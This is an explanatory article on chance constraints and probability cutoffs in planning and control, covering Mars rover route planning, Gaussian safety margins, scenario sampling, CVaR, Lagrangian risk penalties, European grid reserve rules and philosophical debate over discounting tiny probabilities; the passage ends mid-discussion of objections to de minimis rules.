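# Chance constraints and the pruning of improbable outcomes in AI planning and control

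## What it means for a planner to ignore improbable outcomes

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting where each one would lead. Its predictions are uncertain, and many planners either leave out the least probable outcomes or accept them if their probability is below a fixed level. A cutoff is any rule that makes a system ignore outcomes, branches or events because their probability is low. Robot controllers, chess programs, language models and the teams that steer satellites around debris all use cutoffs.

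Suppose a rover on Mars has two routes to the same rock. The short route takes 10 hours along a ledge, with a 0.4% chance of a fall that ends the mission. The long route takes 30 hours and carries no risk. A probability distribution lists the possible results and their probabilities, which for the short route are 99.6% for arrival and 0.4% for a fall.

A planner can choose the route with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Expected value is the same sum with values in place of costs. If losing the rover counts as L hours, the expected cost is 10 + 0.004 × L hours for the short route and 30 hours for the long route, so the two are equal when L is 5,000. If the team counts the loss as 2,000 hours, the short route has an expected cost of 18 hours, and the team sends the rover along the ledge. If it counts the loss as 10,000 hours,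 the short route's expected cost rises to 50 hours, and the team chooses the long route.

A worst-case planner compares routes only by their worst possible results. It takes the long route, and would do so even if the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

Suppose the planner is now given a constraint, a condition that any acceptable plan has to meet. A chance constraint requires that a stated limit hold with at least a given probability, say 99%. The remaining 1% is the risk budget, the total probability of failure that the plan is allowed. Both routes fit within this budget, so the planner takes the faster one, along the ledge. L no longer affects the choice, so the planner picks the same route whether losing the rover counts as 2,000 hours or 2 billion.

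A real rover makes many decisions on the way, so its planner often computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the rover might be in. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) computed such policies for a simulated vehicle on a grid with obstacles. With a 10% budget, the planned path went through a narrow gap. At 1% and 0.1% it went through a wider gap, and at 0.01% it took a longer way round.

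Reducing risk doesn't always require a detour, though. In *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) first planned a rover's route without considering risk, and it ran straight between two hazards. After refinement, the route had a collision risk of 0.29 and a control cost of 18.6. When they considered risk from the start, the figures were 0.006 and 18.4. The risk figures are scores based on distance to obstacles, not crash rates. Their planner penalizes the average result over the worst fraction of cases instead of using a chance constraint, so it accounts for how severe bad outcomes are.

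### Four things a cutoff can do

The 1% budget limits the total probability of failure. The planner still calculates the chance of a fall and counts it toward the budget, but it ignores how bad the fall would be and any risk that fits within the limit. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes limits on a single time step from limits on a whole mission, and calls mission-wide limits arguably more meaningful for some tasks but harder to compute. If the rover accepts an independent 0.4% risk of being lost on each of 100 drives, it meets a 1% limit on every drive but has a 33% chance of being lost by the end.

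A cutoff can also trigger action on a single event. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a fixed threshold. Ono, Pavone and colleagues give this probability threshold as 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. When a threshold applies to each risk separately, nobody has to add up the risks that fall below it. A rover that avoids only ledges with more than a 1% chance of a fall will cross five ledges at 0.8% each, though its overall chance of falling is then 3.9%.

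Other planners delete improbable outcomes from the model before planning starts, for instance by assuming that each action has its most likely result. On the ledge, the most likely result is no fall, so the planner treats the ledge as safe, and it would do the same if the chance of a fall were 40%. Something close to this is routine in model predictive control, where a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2024) note in *CC-VPSTO* that such controllers typically rely on deterministic models, and describe the resulting behaviour as brittle and myopic when the world is random. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) explain part of the reason in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. The optimal plan usually runs up against some limit, as when the shortest flight path passes close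 to a storm, so a tiny disturbance is enough to push the vehicle past it. Optimizing on the simplified model therefore tends to lead the vehicle to places where the deleted outcomes matter.

Finally, a program can delete branches from its search tree, which starts from the present state and splits at every possible action and result. Some deletions are harmless because the program can prove that the branch doesn't matter. RAO\*, a search method for planning under a risk limit, removes states it estimates to be too dangerous, according to *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024). Its estimates are admissible, meaning they never overstate the risk, so a state that looks too dangerous really is. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) accordingly describes the resulting policies as optimal. Forward pruning drops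 branches without such a proof, so it may discard one that matters.

### Why engineers accept cutoffs

Strict worst-case planning often rules out every plan. Engineers commonly model noise with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which gives every error some probability, however large the error. Under this model, a rover has some chance of being over the edge of a cliff even while it follows the long route. Ono, Williams and Blackmore conclude that users must usually accept some risk and should be able to say how much. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) likewise describes worst-case control as difficult to apply to unbounded noise, and Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. A very small risk budget can cause the same problem. In *Convex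 Bound of Nonlinear Dynamical Errors for Covariance Steering* (2025), the margin a plan must keep grows as the allowed risk shrinks, until there may be no feasible plan.

Worst-case planning works when the errors can be bounded. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh et al., 2018) presents a worst-case safety check designed for NASA's Mars 2020 rover, now called Perseverance. The check finds the lowest and highest ground that each wheel could rest on and computes the worst body position from those extremes. GESTALT, the planner on earlier Mars rovers, treated the rover as a point and enlarged every rock by the rover's radius. This was safe, but it often found no path once rocks covered 10% of the ground, and they cover up to 15–20% in Jezero crater, where Perseverance landed. The new check improved on this by using tighter bounds,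 without using probabilities. However, the protection holds only for disturbances inside the assumed bounds, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, so an engineer who sets a bound is choosing to ignore every larger disturbance.

The other reason to ignore improbable outcomes is that considering them all can take too much computation. The robot in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* has four possible moves at each step. Twenty steps make about a trillion sequences, and if each move could end in three ways, the tree would have roughly 4 × 10²¹ branches. Brudermüller and colleagues note that even for one fixed plan, the exact probability of breaking a limit is generally intractable, so they estimate it from random samples. Limited computing power doesn't always force a planner to ignore unlikely outcomes,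 however. Perseverance's processor is too slow to simulate how the rover would settle on the ground at every point of every candidate path, so Otsu and colleagues replaced that calculation with cautious bounds.

A planner could instead put a large cost on failure and minimize expected cost, as in the first version of the rover's choice. Ono, Williams and Blackmore object that a penalty can't guarantee any particular bound on the probability of failure. The penalty is also hard to set, because according to *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, a high one leads to excessive caution and a low one to excessive risk. These objections are fair, but a chance constraint mostly replaces the difficulty of setting a penalty with that of choosing the probability bound, here 1%.

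### The problem of tiny probabilities

Decision theorists consider ignoring improbable outcomes for a different reason. If there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be, an agent that maximizes expected value will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for cutting the probability of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but accepting 50,000 of them looks absurd, because it leaves a chance below one in 10²¹ of getting anything. One proposed remedy is probability discounting, which treats outcomes below some probability as if they had probability zero. Beckstead and Thomas regard the common formulation as fatally flawed because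 the answer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be described as one likely outcome or as a great many slightly different lives, each improbable enough to ignore. Engineers who delete outcomes from a model one at a time have the same problem. A risk budget on total failure avoids it by counting the failures together, though it limits the chance of harm, whereas probability discounting mainly guards against pursuing improbable gains.

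### Stability, exploitability and safety cost

Three tests apply to all these systems. The first is stability, meaning whether small changes in the inputs leave the decision unchanged. Any rule that picks between two routes must switch at some point, so what matters is how much changes when it does. An expected-cost planner switches where the two routes have about the same expected cost, so a small error there does little harm. A planner that allows at most a 1% chance of a fall switches when the estimated chance rises from 0.99% to 1.01%. If losing the rover is counted as 10,000 hours, that switch changes the plan's expected cost from about 109 hours to 30.

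A planner is exploitable if another party can profit from the outcomes it ignores. A rover on Mars that ignores a small chance of falling off a ledge has no opponent who would gain from the fall. In a game, an opponent can steer towards a branch that the program ignores, and the branch is then no longer improbable, because the opponent chooses it. In decision theory, the usual form of exploitation is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that together leave it with a sure loss.

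The cutoff can make a plan less safe by letting some harm through. Ono, Pavone and colleagues simulated a landing on real Martian terrain, minimizing the distance the rover would have to drive afterwards. With the risk of a failed landing limited to 1%, the computed risk was 0.990% and the expected drive was 637.81 metres. When they tightened the limit to 0.1%, the best landing target moved to a different site, the risk fell to 0.016% and the drive rose to 644.82 metres. The looser limit therefore saved seven metres of driving but led to about sixty times the risk. Their algorithm finds its plan by adding a penalty for unsafe landings and adjusting it until the risk is within the limit. At 1%, the penalty settled at about 725 metres of driving, and a mission manager would probably consider losing the lander much worse than that.

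The harm can be far larger when outcomes vary in severity. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers. One has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%. The other has costs of 1, 1.99 and 10 billion with the same probabilities. A planner that minimizes only the cost level exceeded with at most 30% probability chooses the second controller, because its level is 1.99 rather than 2. Any safety engineer would set a much stricter limit than 30%, but a limit of 0.1% has the same defect for disasters rarer than that. Majumdar and Pavone think chance constraints are better suited to yes-or-no failures, and Brudermüller and colleagues restrict their own method to settings where violations are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

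### What the evidence can show

A proof can show that a controller respects its limit on the probability of failure in every case the model covers, including cases too rare to test, but it can't show that the model is right. Simulations can't show that either, because the experimenter chooses the distribution of errors, but they do measure how conservative a method is in practice. Ono, Pavone and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated drives at each of three limits. Failures occurred in 8.05% of drives with a 10% limit, 0.81% with a 1% limit and 0.06% with a 0.1% limit, though the last figure is based on only about six failures.

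Some simulations check a plan without estimating its probability of failure. In December 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another world, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). That check was meant to confirm that the commands would work with the flight software, and it doesn't give a probability of losing the rover.

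Competitions compare complete systems on the same problems, so they can show that a crude cutoff beats a careful calculation on the problems the organizers chose. Adversarial tests can prove that a weakness exists, but they are poor at estimating how often it would matter without an adversary. Field records don't depend on a model's accuracy, but they accumulate slowly for rare events. A team would need about 750 comparable drives without a fatal fall to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 0.4% per drive.

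## The mathematics of a chance constraint

In the 1950s, Standard Oil of New Jersey had to schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) introduced chance constraints to deal with this problem.

Charnes, Cooper and colleagues first modelled the planning as a game against nature, in which the company prepares for the worst demand that the weather could produce within set limits. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) explains why this was unsatisfactory. The model gave the weather a "clairvoyant malevolence" that real weather doesn't have. The company's policy was also to supply all demand, but some weather would create more demand than the company could meet. This had already happened several times, and relieving the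 shortage had taken extraordinary measures outside the company's control. They therefore wrote the policy as a rule that should hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

The plan also had to respond to events during the winter. A decision rule sets each later decision as a function of what the planner has observed by then, for instance a fixed monthly output plus 0.8 barrels for every barrel sold the month before. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) proposed first finding the best probability distributions and then approximating them as closely as possible with rules of a chosen form.

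### One limit with a Gaussian error

In today's notation, the planner minimizes a cost subject to the constraint

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is the decision, such as the amount of oil in store when winter begins, and ξ (xi) is the uncertain quantity, such as the winter's demand. The function g measures how far the outcome exceeds the limit. For heating oil, g is demand minus stock, so it is positive when the company runs short. P is the probability over all possible values of ξ, and δ (delta) is the risk budget.

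With δ = 0.01, the company needs enough oil for 99% of winters. The cheapest stock that meets the constraint is the level that demand exceeds in 1% of winters. In finance, this level is called the value at risk. Geng and Xie (2019) point out in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* that a chance constraint on one limit is the same as requiring the value at risk of g to be zero or less.

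If the errors are Gaussian, the constraint becomes a simple safety margin. Suppose a robot plans to drive at a distance d from a wall. Its real distance is d + ξ, where the position error ξ has an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 10 cm, so about two thirds of errors are smaller than 10 cm. The robot hits the wall if d + ξ is below zero, so the constraint is

P(ξ ≥ −d) ≥ 1 − δ

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a Gaussian error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 falls below t. The bell curve is symmetric, so the probability on the left equals Φ(d/σ). The constraint is then Φ(d/σ) ≥ 1 − δ, which rearranges to

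d ≥ zσ, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

For a budget of 1%, z is 2.33 and the robot needs a margin of about 23 cm. The margin is 31 cm at 0.1% and 48 cm at one in a million. Cutting the risk by a factor of ten thousand only doubles the margin, because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly.

For the same reason, small budgets are very sensitive to the value of σ. If the standard deviation is really 12 cm, the 23 cm margin gives a collision risk of 2.6% instead of 1%. The 48 cm margin gives a risk of about 37 in a million, which is 37 times the budget.

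The formula also works when errors in several directions add up linearly. σ is then the standard deviation of the total error towards the wall. Blackmore, Ono and Williams, in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, apply this kind of reasoning to vehicles with linear motion and Gaussian errors. Their planner predicts the distribution of the vehicle's future positions. If every step adds an independent error of 10 cm, the standard deviation after four steps is 20 cm, and a 1% budget for the fourth step requires a margin of 47 cm.

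### Many limits at once

Most plans must respect many limits. An individual chance constraint gives each limit its own risk budget, while a joint chance constraint gives all of them a shared budget of δ, so that the probability of respecting every limit is at least 1 − δ. The difference matters because small risks add up, as they did over the rover's 100 drives. If the robot takes an independent 1% risk at each of 50 steps beside the wall, its chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

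Planners usually handle a joint constraint by dividing the risk budget among the steps. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), so if the individual budgets add up to 1%, the total risk can't exceed 1%, however the errors are related. An equal split over 50 steps gives each step 0.02%, which raises the robot's margin from 23 cm to 35 cm.

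This split is always safe, but it can be too cautious. If the errors are independent, it is only slightly too cautious, since 50 risks of 0.02% combine to 0.995%. But if a misaligned sensor causes the same error at every step, the robot hits the wall either at every step or at none. Its total risk is then only 0.02%, and 12 cm of the margin is unnecessary. Position errors often persist from one step to the next, so many real cases lie between these two.

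Geng and Xie (2019) warn in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part II)* that the excess caution can be significant when there are many limits, as there typically are in power systems. An equal split also uses up part of the risk budget on steps where no wall is near, so some planners use risk allocation algorithms to divide the budget unevenly.

Another option is to replace all the limits with a single limit on the largest violation. This is exact, but Geng and Xie note that it can destroy the structure that made the separate limits easy to work with.

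### Why exact solutions are rare

Optimization is much easier when the set of acceptable plans is convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. A solver can then keep moving towards better plans without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours. Chance constraints often make the set non-convex. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives a small example that can be read as two supplies covering two uncertain demands. The probability of meeting both demands must be at least 60%. Supplies of 0.5 and 1.5 units achieve 70%, and supplies of 0.75 and 1.25 achieve 66%, but the supplies halfway between them, 0.625 and 1.375, achieve only 46%. Moving from the first plan to the halfway point lowers the second supply below a common demand level of 1.5 without raising the first enough to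 reach its next demand level, 0.75.

The probability can also be hard to compute, because with many sources of error it is an integral over many dimensions. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, cites a proof that computing it is hard even for a single linear limit with each error spread evenly over a fixed range. The planner can simulate instead, but estimating a risk of one in a million to within about 10% takes some 100 million runs for each candidate plan. Nemirovski describes a linear limit with Gaussian errors as essentially the only general case without these difficulties.

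### Sampled scenarios

The scenario approach replaces the probability with a list of examples. The planner draws N random values of ξ and looks for the cheapest plan that respects the limit in all of them. If the limit is convex in x for each value of ξ, the new problem is convex too. The plan depends on the luck of the draw, so the guarantee involves a second probability, β (beta), which is the chance of drawing a sample that leads to a plan over the risk budget. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) gives a simple formula for a large enough sample:

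N ≥ (2/δ) × (ln(1/β) + n)

Here n is the number of decision variables and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the samples are drawn independently from the real distribution.

For one decision variable, a risk budget of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the formula requires 7,992 samples. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to show how demanding the method is. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases the number of samples only to about 29,600, but reducing the risk budget δ increases it in proportion to 1/δ. A budget of one in a million at 95% confidence requires about 8 million samples, each of which adds a constraint to the problem.

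Nemirovski says this growth can't be reduced in general and makes the method prohibitively slow for risk budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less, which engineers sometimes need. Choi and colleagues cite target probabilities of below 10⁻⁴ for the failure of critical structures and roughly 10⁻⁴ for a power grid failing to meet demand.

The plans are also often too cautious. With a 1% risk budget and 95% confidence, the formula requires the robot beside the wall to draw 800 sample errors and stay at least as far from the wall as the largest one. That distance is typically about 31 cm, where the real risk is 0.09%. An exact calculation for this one-variable problem shows that 299 samples would be enough.

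Geng and Xie report that power grid studies commonly find the same excess caution. One cause is that the formula counts every decision variable, although most may have little effect on how many samples are needed. They mention a scheduling problem with thousands of variables in which only about five samples determined the solution.

Choi and colleagues reduce the required sample size by extrapolating. For the robot, their method would draw far fewer errors, take the largest and multiply it by a factor s. With Gaussian errors and s = 1.41, the required sample size grows with the square root of 1/δ instead of 1/δ, so cutting the budget from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by roughly 10 instead of 100. The method requires knowing how quickly the tail of the error distribution thins out, and the proof covers only sufficiently small budgets.

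### Convex approximations and conditional value at risk

The probability of failure is the average of a step function that equals 1 when g is above zero and 0 otherwise. The step function isn't convex, but a planner can replace it with a convex function that never lies below it. The average of the convex function is at least the probability of failure, so any plan that keeps this average within the allowed risk also meets the chance constraint. Nemirovski describes a family of such approximations.

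One member of the family uses an exponential curve. It requires independent sources of error but no sampling, so it works just as easily for tiny risk budgets. If a robot's position error is the sum of 100 independent errors, each averaging zero and at most 1 cm in size, a worst-case planner would leave a margin of 100 cm. For a risk budget δ of one in a million, the exponential method gives a margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)) × √100 cm, or about 53 cm, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian.

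The least cautious member of the family is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst δ of cases. Kelkar and colleagues' rover planner penalized an average of this kind. Writing Z for g(x, ξ) and E for the average over ξ, its formula is

CVaR(Z) = min over b of { b + (1/δ) × E[max(Z − b, 0)] }

For a continuous distribution such as the Gaussian, the minimizing b is the value at risk, the level that Z exceeds with probability δ. The second term then adds the average amount by which Z exceeds that level when it does. If the average of Z over the worst 1% of cases is zero or less, the smallest value of Z among those cases must be too, so the chance constraint holds.

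For the robot with a Gaussian error of 10 cm, the three methods give these margins:

| Risk budget | Exact | CVaR | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 cm | 27 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.1% | 31 cm | 34 cm | 37 cm |
| One in a million | 48 cm | 49 cm | 53 cm |

CVaR makes the robot only slightly more cautious here. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes it as the tightest convex condition that still guarantees the chance constraint, and finds that for small enough budgets a single constant essentially determines how much caution it adds. But CVaR is hard to compute. It rarely has a simple formula, and Nemirovski considers estimating it by simulation impractical for very small budgets, since only a fraction δ of the samples fall in the part of the distribution that matters.

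### Small and large failures count the same

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its severity, which is why the cost of losing the rover had no effect on its route. Suppose two robots normally stop 5 cm short of a line, but each has a 0.5% chance of overshooting it, the first by 1 cm and the second by 10 m. Both satisfy a constraint that allows at most a 1% chance of crossing the line.

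CVaR distinguishes the two robots. Half of the worst 1% of cases are overshoots and half are ordinary stops, so the first robot's average is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 cm, which passes. The second robot's average is (1,000 − 5)/2 = 497.5 cm, which fails. However, CVaR measures harm only as well as g does. If g is a distance, a 2 m overshoot counts as twice as bad as a 1 m overshoot, even if the shorter one ends at a kerb and the longer one in a river.

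Planners who work with sampled data apply a chance constraint by counting failures. In the version that Küçükyavuz and Jiang review, each sampled case scores 1 if the plan fails in it and 0 if it succeeds, and the average score may not exceed δ. With 1,000 sampled winters and δ set to 1%, the heating oil company may leave ten winters uncovered. It saves the most by choosing the ten with the highest demand, so the optimizer gives up the most severe cases first.

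With Gaussian errors this matters less, because σ determines both how large failures are and how often they happen. When the robot with the 23 cm margin crosses the line of the wall, it overshoots it by 3.4 cm on average.

### Uses in power grids and reservoirs

European grid operators must follow a rule of this kind. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so operators keep reserves, which are generators or other equipment that can quickly raise or lower the supply. Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 requires enough reserves to cover imbalances at least 99% of the time, based on historical records. The requirement applies to the reserves that return the grid's frequency to normal, and operators may count slower replacement reserves toward it.

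The rule sets separate limits for shortages and surpluses. Each allows about 88 hours a year outside the covered range, so together they allow up to 175 hours. Like any chance constraint, the rule counts hours regardless of the size of the imbalance. But the regulation also requires the reserve to cover the largest imbalance that one sudden failure could cause, even if such a failure is very rare. Operators may hold less than this if they agree to share reserves with other areas, but in continental Europe and the Nordic countries sharing can't take the reserve below the 99% level. Operators also need an escalation procedure for when there is a severe risk that reserves will fall short.

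Another article of the regulation covers the faster reserves that stop the frequency from drifting further. In continental Europe, these must cover a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW in either direction. Operators there may also calculate the requirement from probabilities, aiming for a shortage at most once in 20 years. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), on the website of Italy's energy regulator, ARERA, concerns this method.

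In Switzerland, hydropower supplies much of the reserve, and a dry season can leave too little on offer to meet the security criterion. *Scarcity Mitigation and Risk-Averse Clearing Model in the Swiss Reserve Market* (Abbaspourtorbati, Cherkaoui and Zima, 2016) describes a real-world application of optimization under uncertainty to this market. The model balances the expected cost of buying reserves against the security criterion to determine how far operators could relax that criterion. When too little reserve is on offer, no plan satisfies a strict chance constraint, so the constraint cannot guide this decision.

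The evidence for reservoirs is thinner. Geng and Xie list water management among the successful applications of chance constraints and cite work from 1991, but that doesn't show that any dam operator currently releases water under such a rule.

Chance constraints on the output of individual power plants are mainly a research subject. In a typical formulation that Geng and Xie review, the planner chooses each generator's output and its share of any correction. If wind power falls 100 MW below the forecast, a generator with a share of 0.3 produces 30 MW more. A joint chance constraint requires all generators and power lines to stay within their limits with a given probability. The most popular solution method splits this into a separate constraint for each limit and assumes Gaussian errors, though Geng and Xie call that assumption doubtful for wind forecasts. They compare methods on standard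 test grids rather than on grids in operation.

Replacing uncertain quantities with a single best guess is simpler than using chance constraints. Roald, Pozo and colleagues, in *Power Systems Optimization under Uncertainty*, describe this as a common approach that may work well in many practical applications. It can also fail badly. In simulations of real grids, *Chance-constrained optimal power flow* found that standard dispatch often pushed power lines well beyond their ratings when renewable output fluctuated. But *A Review on Machine Learning Applications in Chance-Constrained Power System Optimization* (2025) still names heavy computation, excess caution and assumptions about the distribution of errors as obstacles to using chance constraints.

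## Bounding the chance of harm compared with ignoring improbable gains

An agent that uses probability discounting deletes improbable outcomes, good or bad, before it computes expected value. Determinization, which gives each action one definite result, also drops both unlikely gains and unlikely harms. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a specified failure, without changing how expected value is calculated.

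### An offer and a threat

Suppose two agents each use a probability limit of one in a million. The first ignores any outcome less probable than that. The second maximizes expected value but keeps the probability of a catastrophe at or below the limit.

Suppose a stranger offers a chance-constrained agent and a discounting agent a ticket that costs 1 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a trillion. The expected gain is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² − 1 = 999. Losing 1 isn't a catastrophe, so the constraint allows the purchase and the chance-constrained agent buys the ticket. The discounting agent refuses because it treats the prize as impossible.

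Suppose each agent faces a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe that could be arbitrarily bad, and can remove it by paying 1. The discounting agent ignores the threat. The chance-constrained agent does too, if it counts the catastrophe only as a failure under its constraint, because the risk is already a thousand times smaller than its limit and the constraint gives it no reason to reduce the risk further.

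| Agent | Buys the ticket | Pays to remove the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value | Yes | Yes, if the harm exceeds a billion |
| Discounts improbable outcomes | No | No |
| Has a chance constraint, with harm only in the constraint | Yes | No |
| Has a chance constraint, with harm in the expected value too | Yes | Yes, if the harm exceeds a billion |

An agent that counts harm only in its constraint will pursue an improbable gain while ignoring an equally improbable disaster. Engineers build planners this way. For example, Ono, Pavone and colleagues simulated a Mars landing in which a failed landing appeared only in the constraint.

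The two agents can also differ over harm when there are many threats. Two thousand independent threats, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to a probability of about two in a million. The chance-constrained agent has to remove half of them, while a discounting agent that looks at each threat separately ignores them all.

### The price of a failure

A chance constraint often has the same effect as putting a price on failure. Let C(x) be the expected cost of plan x without counting failure, F(x) its probability of failure and δ the risk budget. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimizing under constraints, combines them using a price λ (lambda):

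C(x) + λ × (F(x) − δ)

The term λδ is the same for every plan, so minimizing the Lagrangian means minimizing C(x) + λF(x), which is the expected cost if each failure adds a cost of λ. Suppose the plan that minimizes this sum has a failure probability of exactly δ. Any plan with a lower C must have a higher F, since otherwise its sum would be smaller, and so it violates the chance constraint. The chosen plan therefore has the lowest C of all plans that meet the constraint.

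Ono, Pavone and colleagues' algorithm adjusts this penalty. Each round of the search solves an ordinary expected-cost problem, and because raising the penalty never increases the risk, 10 to 30 rounds are typically enough.

So when the budget stops a planner from choosing a lower-cost plan, the planner acts much like an expected-cost minimizer and doesn't ignore small risks. If λ is 5,000 hours, it accepts an extra 0.1% risk only if this saves at least five hours, and an extra one-in-a-million risk only if this saves at least 18 seconds.

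The implied penalty for failure, λ, depends on the risk budget and the terrain, not on the value of the rover. In the simulated Mars landing, λ was 725 metres of driving with a 1% budget, 801 metres with 0.1% and 910 metres with 0.01%. Making the budget a hundred times stricter raised the penalty for losing the lander by only about a quarter. On this terrain, a team that valued the lander at one kilometre of driving would have accepted a risk of less than 0.01%.

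A chance constraint can also give no weight to risk that stays within the budget. With its 1% budget, the rover in the first example took a ledge with a 0.4% chance of a fall to save 20 hours, and it would have done the same to save one minute. If the chance of a fall were 1.1%, it would avoid the ledge even if the long route took a year. An expected-cost minimizer that valued the rover at 5,000 hours would avoid the ledge in the one-minute case and take it in the one-year case.

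Sometimes no penalty for failure produces a plan whose risk exactly equals the budget. Suppose the rover's budget is 0.1%, so it has to take the 30-hour route, which has no risk. A planner that minimizes expected time plus expected penalty takes the ledge, with a risk of 0.4%, if the penalty is below 5,000 hours, and the 30-hour route if it is higher. The highest minimum of the Lagrangian, at λ = 5,000, is 25 hours, which is five hours less than the real optimum. This difference is called a duality gap. The rover could close the gap by taking the ledge with a probability of 25%, which gives a total risk of 0.1% and an expected time of 25 hours, but a mission team might not want to leave the choice to a random draw.

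This is why the risk in the simulated Mars landing was so far below its 0.1% limit. At a risk penalty of about 800 metres, the best target switched sites and the risk jumped past 0.1%. The algorithm's error bound still puts the plan's cost within 0.67 metres of the lowest possible within the limit. If every plan exceeds the limit, no penalty works and the algorithm reports that the problem has no solution, whereas a planner that minimizes expected cost would still choose the least bad plan.

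Ono, Pavone and colleagues prefer a cap to "an arbitrary cost penalty" because the people responsible for space missions usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. Their algorithm meets the limit by finding the right penalty, so the familiar objection that a penalty can't guarantee such a limit, repeated in a NASA Tech Briefs (2013) summary of the work, is too strong if taken literally. But nobody knows in advance which penalty will give a 1% risk, and a committee can more easily agree on 1% than on a penalty in metres. It would be useful for the planner to report the penalty it finds as well.

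### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Philosophers who defend probability discounting are mostly worried about improbable gains. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. Each possible value of n adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximize expected utility in such situations will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the utilities. Nicholas Smith (2014) argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rationality doesn't require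 us to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability.

These arguments give little support to the caps that engineers use. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) reports that Monton suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion. A 1% risk budget is 20 trillion times larger. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in ten thousand, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Even that is well below the rover's 0.4% risk of a fall.

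A harm cap also doesn't stop an agent from paying the mugger, unless someone defines the likely bad result as the failure. In the earlier example, the devil offers to multiply a dying person's extra years by ten in exchange for cutting the chance of getting them by 0.1%. If getting no extra years counts as a failure and the risk budget is 1%, the person can accept ten trades, which leave a 99.004% chance of ten billion years, but an eleventh would break the constraint.

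Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for sometimes rounding very improbable outcomes down to zero, which is that evidence is usually too coarse to give them a definite probability. When the goal is to set a limit on the chance of harm, the same coarseness is a reason for caution, because a team that can't tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk can't show that it has met a one-in-a-billion limit.

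### Which objections apply to a harm cap

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, criticize rules that let people ignore a sufficiently small risk. They imagine an analyst comparing two playground paints purely on health risks, where the only difference is that one paint could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If this risk is below the threshold, an analyst following the rule must rate the paints as equally good, even though the other paint is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. This violates the dominance principle, which also comes up in Isaacs's *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016).

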